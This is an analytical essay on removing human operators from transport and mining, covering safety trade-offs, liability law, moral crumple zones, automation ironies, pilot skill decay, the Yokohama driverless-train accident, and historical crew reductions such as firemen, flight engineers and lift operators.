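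Shared software also has an advantage, because one repair fixes every vehicle. And a strict standard can lead to more deaths if it keeps a safer machine out of service. Suppose, for illustration, that human operators cause 100 deaths a year, a machine available now would cause 80, and five more years of development would bring that down to 50. Waiting those five years would mean 100 additional deaths. If early approval froze the design, waiting would save 30 lives a year afterwards and offset those deaths in just over three years. If developers would improve the machine just as fast in service, waiting would save no lives later to offset them. Much therefore depends on whether the machine keeps improving after approval, which is a good argument for ITF's proposal that operators should have to report incidents and that everyone should learn from them.

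The argument about delay is weakest for airliners. Two-pilot crews already have a very good safety record, so a safer machine could save few lives, while a bad one could kill hundreds of people in a single crash. The argument is much stronger for mine trucks, because automating them protects their drivers and a failure endangers few other people.

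## Who is liable when no operator is on board?

Even a system that meets a strict safety standard will sometimes kill someone, and the victim's family will want compensation. With no driver or pilot to blame, the family may seek it from whoever runs the service or makes the software, and that risk could deter either from automating.

### One accident, with and without a driver

Suppose a train hits a car stalled on a level crossing and kills the person inside, although the train had room to stop. Legal details vary by country, but there are five main kinds of liability.

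Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and the family has to prove that the failure happened and that it caused the death. An employer is also liable for its staff's negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Under strict liability, whoever runs a dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, and nobody has to prove carelessness. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays if a defect in its product caused the harm. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The purpose of criminal liability is to punish. Prosecutors need stronger proof than a family seeking compensation does, and the most serious charges usually require something worse than ordinary carelessness.

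| Kind of liability | Driver aboard | Nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The driver failed to watch the track or brake | Someone made a careless decision earlier, such as a manager who ignored faults in the obstacle detector |
| Employer's liability for staff | The railway pays for the driver's mistake | The railway pays if other staff, such as a controller, were careless |
| Strict liability | The railway pays | The railway pays |
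| Product liability | The maker pays if, say, the brakes were defective | The maker also pays if the obstacle detector was defective |
| Criminal liability | Prosecutors can charge the driver | Prosecutors need a case against managers or a company |

Only strict liability works the same way with or without a driver. Under other liability rules, removing the driver shifts the blame towards managers and manufacturers and makes the claim harder to prove. It is much harder for a family to show that a neural network was defective than that a driver was looking at a phone. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi et al., 2022) argues that even an expert with the company's documents, training data and logs could struggle to prove such a defect. Different firms may also have supplied the data, the software and the vehicle, and each can blame the others.

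On the other hand, replacing a driver with a machine may leave a company with fewer defences. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite a 1957 American case about a pedestrian who crossed a road improperly. The court reasoned that even an efficient driver is not a mechanical robot that could have avoided the accident. A company can't easily make that argument when the driver is a robot.

### Airlines, railways and mines

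Airlines already face something close to strict liability for passengers on international flights. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline must compensate passengers for death or injury in an accident on board, up to a little over $200,000 each, regardless of who or what was flying. Above that limit, the airline can avoid liability only by proving that neither it nor its staff were negligent, or that someone else was solely to blame. Removing the pilots would make that defence more useful, because the airline could argue that the software's maker caused the crash. The airline or its insurer would still have to pay compensation up to the limit, and could then try to recover the money from the maker.

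The passenger rules do not cover people on the ground, such as those a pilotless cargo aircraft might hit. These people have to rely on national law.

Removing the driver matters more for railways because their liability depends more on the employer's responsibility for its staff. Under a 1908 federal law, American railroads' liability even to their own injured workers is based on negligence. If a train run by software hits a track worker, the worker has to show that someone else in the company was careless.

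The question of liability affects mines least. The likely victims are employees, who can usually claim workers' compensation without proving fault, often in exchange for giving up the right to sue their employer. The larger legal threat to the company is workplace-safety law. In Western Australia, this law puts duties on the mining company and on those who design and supply its equipment, and managers can go to prison for industrial manslaughter. All of this applies whether or not a truck has a driver. Liability law therefore gave mines little reason to keep drivers, though they had much stronger financial reasons to automate first.

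### Autopilots in court

In 1947 an American military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under automatic control while most of its crew played cards and read books. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) looked at American court cases and found that as autopilots took over more of the flying, responsibility for crashes mostly stayed with pilots and airlines rather than shifting to the autopilots' makers.

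In one case, an airliner's autopilot malfunctioned and caused a sudden manoeuvre that injured a passenger, a day after mechanics had replaced part of it. The jury sided with the airline, but a California appeal court reversed the verdict, holding that the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. In another case, a small aircraft crashed in the wake of a jet, and the court blamed the pilot for not switching on the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. An airline or pilot could therefore be held responsible for an accident whether the autopilot was on or off.

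Manufacturers did better in court. After an airliner flew into a mountain, the plaintiffs argued that the crew had accidentally switched off the autopilot because a switch had no guard. The court cleared the manufacturer, Bendix, because its manual warned of the danger. One aircraft maker lost a case where there was enough evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. But crashes tend to destroy such evidence, and aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs very rarely beat autopilot makers.

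An American regulation also makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. For small aeroplanes, certification guidance allows a pilot three seconds to start correcting an autopilot fault in cruise and one second during an approach. An autopilot that leaves that much time meets the standard, so a pilot who takes longer appears to be at fault. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies supporting either figure.

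Pilot error has been called "the most convenient explanation for all parties except the pilot". That is fair about reputations but less so about money, because the airline normally pays for its pilots' mistakes. Published judgments also leave out cases settled privately, in which manufacturers may have paid.

Elish and Hwang conclude that driverless cars are unlikely to cause a legal crisis, since courts adapted to the autopilot without one. But courts could do that because there was always a pilot to hold responsible. The injured passenger's case is a better guide to an aircraft with no pilot, because the company running the machine had to explain what went wrong.

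### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) later named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The cockpit's design made recovery harder because neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The nose also rose so far that the computer rejected its readings and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus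 already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

A French appeal court took a different view in May 2026, 17 years after the crash, when it convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Prosecutors had blamed poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a lower court had cleared both companies in 2023, finding some imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal the conviction.

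So blame placed on an operator can later shift to companies. But each company was fined only €225,000, which is the maximum and less than €1,000 per death. A Paris court imposed the same maximum fine on the Spanish airline Swiftair in September 2026 for manslaughter in a 2014 crash in the Sahel (allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026)). Fines of this size can't deter an airline from automating, though a conviction may hurt its reputation.

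Operators don't always become crumple zones. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. Newspapers blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians couldn't have known the machine had malfunctioned, and that after months of work investigators had already found the cause by the time the press reported the overdoses. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and it looks as though they could have stopped it.

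### Who was punished for Lac-Mégantic?

Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so prosecutions are a hard test of her idea. The Lac-Mégantic disaster, which also led to the American dispute over crew size, fits that idea only partly.

The engineer had parked the oil train with seven hand brakes on when it needed at least 17. He also tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, which hid the shortfall. The railway's management quickly blamed him, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* lists 18 causes and contributing factors. The railway had patched a locomotive engine with a material too weak for the job, and the engine caught fire that night. Firefighters shut the engine down, following the railway's instructions, so the air brakes slowly leaked until they could no longer help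 hold the train. The railway trained its staff poorly, and the regulator had not always followed up on recurring problems.

After the Lac-Mégantic rail disaster, prosecutors charged the engineer, a dispatcher and an operations manager with criminal negligence. A jury acquitted all three in January 2018 after nine days of deliberation, according to DW's *Trio acquitted in Canada rail disaster* (2018). The following month, six people, including the railway's president, pleaded guilty to a lesser offence of failing to make sure the brakes would hold. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Finding of Guilt and Guilty Pleas in Lac-Mégantic Cases* (2018) records that five were fined C$50,000 each, while the engineer received a six-month conditional sentence.

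The engineer got the heaviest personal penalty, as Elish's idea would predict. But he had real control over the brakes, the jury refused to convict him of the serious charge, and the court punished his superiors too.

Companies paid the compensation. Of the 24 companies in a class action, only Canadian Pacific, a larger railway that had carried the oil earlier in its journey, refused to contribute to a fund of about C$460 million, according to CFJC Today's *Court of Appeal upholds ruling that CP Rail was not liable* (2025). The courts found it not liable. The Court of Appeal considered the faults of the engineer and his employer the only "logical, direct, and immediate cause", according to a summary by SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal (Saint-Arnaud, *Lac-Mégantic*, 2026).

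The safety board found 18 causes and the court only one because investigators look for everything worth fixing, while a court has to decide who pays. If software had parked the train, the victims would have had a stronger reason to pursue the software's supplier, especially since the railway filed for bankruptcy within weeks of the disaster.

### The safety driver in Arizona

The moral crumple zone fits the Uber case better. In March 2018 one of the company's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) reports that the automatic braking was disabled to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", so the safety driver was supposed to intervene. The car did not alert the driver either, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona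 State Law Journal.

Soon after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber would probably not be at fault but that the driver might face charges. A county attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports.

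The driver bore some of the blame, since video showed them looking down just before the impact. But Uber had designed a test in which one person's attention was the last protection against a software error, and people are bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene.

If the car had been empty, prosecutors would have had no driver to charge. They might then have looked harder at the company, or they might have charged no one. Removing the operator may therefore leave no one criminally responsible, even if the victim's family gets paid.

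### Laws for vehicles without drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 fills much of this gap for road vehicles by requiring every self-driving vehicle to have a responsible company, called an "authorised self-driving entity", named in advance. ITF defines this entity as the body that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation. It could be the manufacturer, a software designer or a joint venture between them. The entity answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives, and can be fined or lose its authorisation.

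A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car properly signals them to. If nobody aboard is in charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. Companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information from the regulator or provide false information, and senior managers can be guilty too. Compensation is simpler because, under a 2018 law, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

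The Act received royal assent in May 2024, but its main provisions depend on detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The Act doesn't cover trains or aircraft, though a similar law for them is easy to imagine, since a licensed company already runs every service.

The European Union's revised product liability directive covers all three industries. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects that arise from updates under their control. It also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect when the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology's complexity makes proving it excessively difficult.

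As of 5 December 2026, member states have four days left to write the directive into national law. It applies only to products that go on the market after 9 December, so today's driverless metros stay under the old rules. Only individuals can claim under it, so a mining company that wants compensation for a wrecked truck has to rely mainly on its contract with the supplier.

### Has liability stopped anything?

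There is little evidence that liability has stopped a project in rail, aviation or mining. It was not the main obstacle to driverless trains in London, one-person trains in New York or eMCO in Europe. Paris, Rio Tinto and Suncor removed drivers without waiting for a new liability law.

The closest example is Uber, which ended its self-driving car tests in Arizona soon after Herzberg's death. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to that decision, but the death was reason enough to stop, and the effect of that fear is hard to separate from the effect of lost public trust.

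A rough calculation also suggests that liability isn't the main thing stopping large airlines. Removing one pilot from a 12-hour flight would save about $3,000 on the illustrative figures used for eMCO. If a crash cost the airline and its insurers $1 billion (also illustrative), the savings from a million flights would pay for three additional crashes. Aviation's target of one fatal accident in 10 million hours is about 1.2 per million flights of that length. The accident rate could therefore more than triple before liability cancelled the saving, but regulators would ground the aircraft long before that.

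The lack of public evidence that liability keeps people aboard is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because a company that drops an idea on its lawyers' advice has no reason to announce it, and insurers' quotes are usually private. Liability probably matters most to small companies, because one disaster can cost far more than they own. A start-up with self-driving rail wagons or pilotless cargo aircraft may need insurance before customers will use it, and an insurer with no accident record to consult may charge a high price or refuse. If a company published such a refusal, or a quote at least as large as its expected savings on labour, that would be much better evidence that liability keeps people aboard.

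## How much control do the remaining humans have?

Uber relied on its safety driver to brake, but a person at the controls can't always prevent an accident. Pilots, train drivers and control-room staff face a similar problem. To intervene successfully, they need enough time, the right information, recent practice and the authority to act. Automation can take away any of these even when a person is still on duty.

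### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why taking over from a machine is hard. Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance and leave the rest to people, often an arbitrary collection of rare and difficult jobs. Automation also removes the routine work through which people learned how the process behaves. An operator who has mostly watched for years may have become a beginner again, yet has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than it normally does.

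An operator taking over also needs to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people about to run an industrial plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't reliably check those decisions.

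Bainbridge's advice depended on whether the process can stop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically, as a mine truck does. An aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. If a failure unfolds within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. Bainbridge thought that if engineers can't make that response reliable, they shouldn't build a plant whose failure would be unacceptable. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

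### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of experience, in a simulator. The pilots still handled the controls reasonably well by hand, although only two said they practised at least sometimes with all the aids switched off.

The pilots did much worse at the mental tasks that automation normally handles. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one completed the test without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the approach by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum height.

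The researchers also simulated instrument failures with the usual alerts disabled. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but many did not handle it well. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practised such problems in training did no better.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more mistakes. Off-task thoughts had a correlation of 0.56 with navigation errors and 0.76 with stall warnings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation with navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. These correlations also can't show that mind-wandering caused the pilots' skills to decline.

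Manual skills can fade too. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had 57 Airbus pilots land by hand after the autopilot failed. The airline assigned nearly all of them, so the sample wasn't limited to confident volunteers. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains strayed outside the licensing limits, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous month and the first officers 16.6. The gap in accuracy between the groups was very large (effect size r of about 0.73 sideways and 0.74 vertically).

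But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, partly addressed this by testing 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. The long-haul pilots still did worse, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. These findings are compatible with the 747 results because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors.

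Regulators already require some practice. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours before they resume their duties. But in 2016 a government auditor found that the FAA lacked a good way to know how often pilots flew by hand. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* quotes a complaint that many airlines discourage or prohibit manual practice on normal flights.

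Letting skills fade can be a sensible choice. In Gan and Gan's numerical example, an organisation with an excellent automatic checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5 percent when it first fails, because the staff no longer practise. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75 percent. At those rates, the better checker lets fewer errors through overall unless it is down more than about 19 percent of the time. Accepting the loss of skill therefore makes sense if all errors do equal harm, but not if an error during an outage can destroy an aircraft.

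### Can people keep watch?

Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, studied monitoring in the same 16 pilots. While another pilot flew, each had to call out assigned altitudes as the aircraft reached them. They missed 35 of 142 callouts, about a quarter, even with an experimenter sitting behind them.

Interruptions explain some of the missed callouts. The pilots made 82 percent of the callouts when they had nothing else to do, but only 42 percent when they were talking or operating equipment. Still, 20 of the 35 misses happened when the pilot was not visibly busy. Mind-wandering probably accounts for some of those, since pilots reported it in 36 percent of the researchers' spot checks.

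Performance did not decline over the monitoring periods, which averaged 16.5 minutes. These were too short to test Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention, although laboratory studies usually find most of the decline within 15 minutes. In a real cockpit, other tasks interrupt monitoring before it becomes exhausting, but they also cause pilots to miss things.

A monitor who catches three-quarters of deviations is worth having. Adding a second one would cut the misses to one deviation in 16 only if the two made their mistakes independently, and people in the same cockpit often make the same mistake. In 2013 an airliner crashed at San Francisco after slowing to an unsafe speed during its approach. None of the pilots in the cockpit noticed in time, although the airspeed was displayed in front of them.

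### Air France 447, second by second

Several of these weaknesses occurred together on Air France flight 447 in 2009. The captain left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The timings below come from the *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

| Time after autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
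| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speed readings |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 45 seconds | The second co-pilot starts calling the captain |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, and the flying pilot keeps raising the nose |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns to an aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
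| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The original fault was brief, but the crew's response to it led to a stall. The captain came back after the stall had begun and had to work out why it had happened. BEA concluded that the crew never connected the lost readings with the procedure for them and never recognised the stall.

The pilots had practised recently, though the practice apparently didn't help. Both co-pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months. All three pilots had made at least six landings in three months, twice the number the American rule requires. But landing practice gives little experience of flying by hand at cruising altitude, where this emergency began.

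Authority was also unclear. The second co-pilot repeatedly told the flying pilot to descend and, after about a minute and a half, took over the controls. The flying pilot took them back almost at once without announcing it, so for a few seconds it was uncertain which of them was flying.

### Who supervises a driverless train?

Unattended metros leave less for people to do in the first seconds of an emergency. When engineers converted line 1 in Paris, they designed the trains to brake automatically in any situation the system could not interpret. According to Île-de-France Mobilités, staff in doubt cut the power to the line, which also triggered emergency braking. They could then investigate.

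Few staffing ratios have been published. The Yokohama Seaside Line, a driverless railway of about 11 km in Japan, had three dispatchers on duty in 2019. One watched the power supply and other equipment, while two watched all the trains and stations. The fleet had about 18 trains, so each of those two watched at most about nine. They could make announcements, operate platform gates and stop one train or all of them.

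Paris added 58 supervisors and assistants on line 1, which had a planned fleet of 49 trains. If each post needs four people to cover the week (an illustrative figure), about 14 of them would be on duty at once. They joined existing staff, so the full ratio of staff to trains was higher. A mine controller may oversee about 25 trucks but rarely needs to brake one in an emergency, because the trucks stop by themselves.

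Dispatchers can't watch every vehicle continuously. A dispatcher who did nothing but check nine trains in turn, for five seconds each, would see each one only once every 45 seconds. Remote supervision therefore depends on automatic systems that detect danger and stop the vehicle before a person understands what has happened.

### Eight seconds in Yokohama

On 1 June 2019, a Yokohama Seaside Line train set off backwards from its terminus. About eight seconds later it hit the buffer at 25 km/h, although the buffer was designed for only 10 km/h. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

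The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traced the accident to a wire that carried the direction command to the motors. The wire had rubbed against a steel edge and broken more than half an hour earlier. Without a new command, the motor controller used the last direction in its memory. The equipment that reported the train's direction to the station read a different wire, which still worked, so the station's computer registered the train as ready to go the right way and sent it off. Nothing on board could detect this kind of backward movement.

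The dispatchers received no alarm before the train left. They learned of the problem when their screens showed the emergency brake had come on and a passenger called to report the crash. They then stopped every train on the line. They had the authority to intervene, but not the information or the time to help the passengers on that train.

A driver would probably have prevented this accident. At the train's average acceleration, a driver who began ordinary braking after three seconds could have stopped within about 8 metres, and the buffer was some 25 metres away. The design may have depended on a driver without anyone realising it. The board found that the motor controller's memory function came from ordinary trains, and that the companies had not studied carefully enough how safety differs when nobody is driving.

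The Japan Times (2019) reported that service resumed three days later with drivers in control. The company then changed the software so that the motors run only on a live direction command and the emergency brake comes on if a train moves without one. The station now receives the same direction signal as the motors. The company also added protection to the wiring and analysed the system for other hazards. Officials attended tests for a return to automatic running in late August. Unlike a driver, who can protect only one train at a time, these changes protect the whole fleet, but only against faults of this kind.

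### The accidents that crews prevent

The best argument for keeping crews is that accident records include those who failed, like the crew of flight 447, but leave out most of those who noticed a fault early and dealt with it. If a driver had stopped the Yokohama train after a few metres, the event would probably never have appeared in the injury statistics.

Few studies count such saves. One of the clearest counts covers pilot illness on scheduled airlines, where another pilot landed safely in all 51 recorded cases. This is strong evidence that a second pilot helps, although 51 successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent. Illness is easier to count than a subtle mistake that a colleague corrects with a few words.

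To count more of the accidents that crews prevent, researchers would have to record faults on ordinary journeys and estimate how many would have caused an accident without a crew. That estimate depends on what the machine would have done instead. Flight 447's autopilot disconnected when the speed readings became unreliable, which makes sense only if pilots are there to take over. A crew that takes over successfully has prevented an accident, but an aircraft designed to fly without pilots would need another way to respond. The researchers would also have to subtract the accidents that crews cause.

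Accidents that people prevent without leaving a record are therefore a good reason for caution about removing people from a system designed around them. They are a weaker objection to a driverless metro that has run for years, because its accident record already includes any crashes a driver would have prevented.

### Presence and control

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes between a human whose approval the system needs before it can proceed (a gate) and one who can intervene in a system that otherwise carries on (a switch). The Yokohama dispatchers were a switch and had eight seconds to intervene.

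A gate gives a person more time, but their approval means little if they don't know what they are approving. Mine controllers have ordered trucks to tip their loads while the light was red. After an earthquake derailed another driverless train in Japan, a dispatcher turned the power back on to move it to a station by remote control, and sparks and smoke came from under the floor. Baum and Laux argue that people with a role in the process need the capacity, information and authority to carry it out.

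People have the most control when the machine can stop safely by itself and stay stopped until they respond. A metro or mine controller can then check cameras or send someone to look before deciding whether to restart it. Frequent small disruptions also keep controllers in practice. The arrangement still fails if the machine doesn't detect the danger, or if controllers handle so many vehicles that they restart them without thinking.

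A driver on an automatically driven train has less time but a direct view of the track, and braking takes little skill, so the main weakness is inattention. Pilots have full authority but can't stop the aircraft while they work out what is wrong. They have real control if the aircraft stays stable during that time and they have practised flying by hand and diagnosing unfamiliar faults.

People come closest to being merely present when they watch alone over a machine that seldom fails, with only seconds to act when it does. Uber's safety driver was in that position and took the criminal blame. Such a person may still catch some errors, as the pilots made three-quarters of their callouts, but is far too unreliable to be the last protection against a fatal crash.

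## What was different where operators were removed?

Unions fought one-person trains in New York and eMCO in Europe, but a union also objected to Suncor's driverless mine trucks, which went ahead. If unions object to nearly every removal, their objections alone can't explain why some succeed and others fail. Looking only at trains and aircraft that still carry crews makes it easy to mistake union resistance for the cause.

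Completed removals are also easy to overlook. Few people think of a lift as a driverless vehicle, though paid operators used to drive them.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The fireman on a steam locomotive tended the fire and the boiler. A diesel has neither, but American railroads had agreed to keep firemen on most of their diesels. The unions argued that the fireman was a second lookout who could take over if the engineer collapsed. Pilots' unions now make a similar argument for keeping the second pilot.

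A presidential commission issued its recommendations in February 1962. The railroads accepted them reluctantly, while the commission's union members dissented or filed separate statements, according to Presidential Emergency Board 154's *PEB 154 Report*. Talks failed, and a national rail strike loomed. On 28 August 1963, Congress sent the dispute to an arbitration board through *Public Law 88-108*. The board ruled that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains were "not necessary" and that railroads should phase them out. Time described the arbitration as the first that Congress had ever imposed in peacetime.

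Firemen with at least ten years of service could generally stay until they retired. Railroads could move those with two to ten years to comparable jobs and dismiss the newest with severance pay. The unions could keep firemen on a tenth of the crews.

The award lasted only two years, and the two sides then fought over which rules applied. They were still in court in January 1970, when Judge Corcoran ruled in *Bangor and Aroostook Railroad Company v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen* on crew sizes after the award expired. A 1972 agreement let the job disappear as firemen retired or became engineers.

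The job lasted for decades after its original purpose was gone, and only an act of Congress broke the deadlock. By contrast, state law keeps New York subway conductors' old terms in force until their union agrees to new ones.

### The flight engineer

Flight engineers sat behind the two pilots and managed the engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure. From 1948 an American rule required one on every new airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload and certified the DC-9, a small jet, for two pilots.

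The pilots' union, ALPA, wanted a crew of three on the similar Boeing 737. In 1970 arbitrators required a third crew member at United, which flew the aircraft that way until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. In 1971 another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines use two, citing its quiet skies and fair weather. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the airline cut the crew to two, and they accepted the change only in 1979. Crew size on the same aircraft therefore depended on its operating domain and the airline's labour contract.

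The dispute escalated after the FAA certified a larger DC-9 for two pilots in 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that the government reached an agreement with ALPA that averted a walkout set for 2 March 1981, then appointed a task force. Its three members, a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general, had 120 days to do their work.

McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) unanimously found in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* that two pilots could fly the new DC-9 safely and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They reached the same conclusion about the planned Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310.

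The task force could examine the accident record of jets that already flew with two-person crews. In 1980, these jets made about 42 percent of scheduled passenger departures in the United States, or about 1.7 million flights. None of the roughly four million airline passenger flights that year had a fatal accident. By the rule of three used earlier for failure-free tests, we can be 95 percent confident that the fatal accident rate for flights with two-person crews was below about one in 560,000. One year's record was therefore only moderately strong evidence, but jets had been flying with two pilots since the mid-1960s.

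Studies by interested parties disagreed about the safety of two-person crews. Boeing found that jets with two-person crews had the better safety record, while ALPA found that these crews reported more altitude errors. McLucas and colleagues noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to. McLucas's group rejected the idea that either side cared only about money or jobs, since unnecessary costs could bankrupt an airline and a crash would hurt its business.

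Airlines removed flight engineers mainly by buying new aircraft. Many engineers kept working on older jets, some into the 2000s. At many American airlines, a junior pilot filled the third seat and could later become a co-pilot, so members of the pilots' union had less to lose than career engineers did. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* now describes the two-person crew as "rigorously tested and proven to be safe", and uses that history to argue against reducing the crew to one pilot.

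### Lift operators

A lift operator controlled the car with a lever, lined it up with the floor and worked the doors. Small apartment buildings had push-button lifts by the early twentieth century, but large office buildings kept operators for decades longer, partly because a bank of busy lifts needs coordination.

In September 1945, thousands of New York's lift operators and other building workers went on strike for about a week, making it hard for people to reach offices on upper floors. Manufacturers began selling automatic control for groups of lifts in large buildings around 1950, and owners switched to it over the following decades. The strike gave owners one reason to want automatic lifts, and wages and the new equipment gave them others.

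Lift operators had no national settlement like the firemen's. What they received depended on their employer and any local union contract, and some moved to other jobs in the same building.

Lifts were well suited to automation. The shaft keeps people out of the car's path, interlocks stop the car from moving with its doors open, and a stopped car is usually safe while passengers wait for help. Each car needed an operator on every shift, so the saving per car was large, as it is for mine trucks. The building's owner paid for the new equipment and kept the savings.

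### Robotaxis on public roads

Robotaxis show that a vehicle doesn't need a fence or a tunnel to run without a driver. By September 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offered driverless rides in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). On 14 October it opened the service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

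Waymo says little about the size of its fleet. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles. The ten largest city fleets total at least 3,600 cars.

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). By Bloomberg's estimates, that is roughly 24 rides per car per day. But nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger, so it is unclear how much of the saving on drivers becomes profit.

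State governments mostly decide whether a robotaxi may carry passengers, while federal standards govern the vehicle's design. Waymo's cars still have steering wheels and meet those standards. Amazon's Zoox builds cars without steering wheels, so it needed an exemption. In July 2026 it received the first one for a commercial driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026).

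Waymo had no taxi drivers of its own to replace. The drivers who lose work to it mostly drive for other companies, often as independent contractors, so they have no contract with Waymo that could block its cars. They can lobby politicians, but they can't withhold consent as New York's conductors can.

### Driverless trucks and the warning triangle

Driverless road trucks are at an earlier stage. One obstacle was an American rule that when a truck stops on a highway, the driver must put out warning triangles or flares in front of it and behind it within ten minutes. A truck with nobody aboard can't do this.

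In 2023 Waymo and the truck-automation company Aurora asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. They had tested the beacons with 48 drivers on a track and more than 7,000 vehicles passing a parked truck in Texas. The regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), refused in December 2024. In *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), it explained that the companies had not shown the beacons would be at least as safe. They had asked for industry-wide permission for a loosely defined device, and neither study described the weather. Transport unions also opposed the request.

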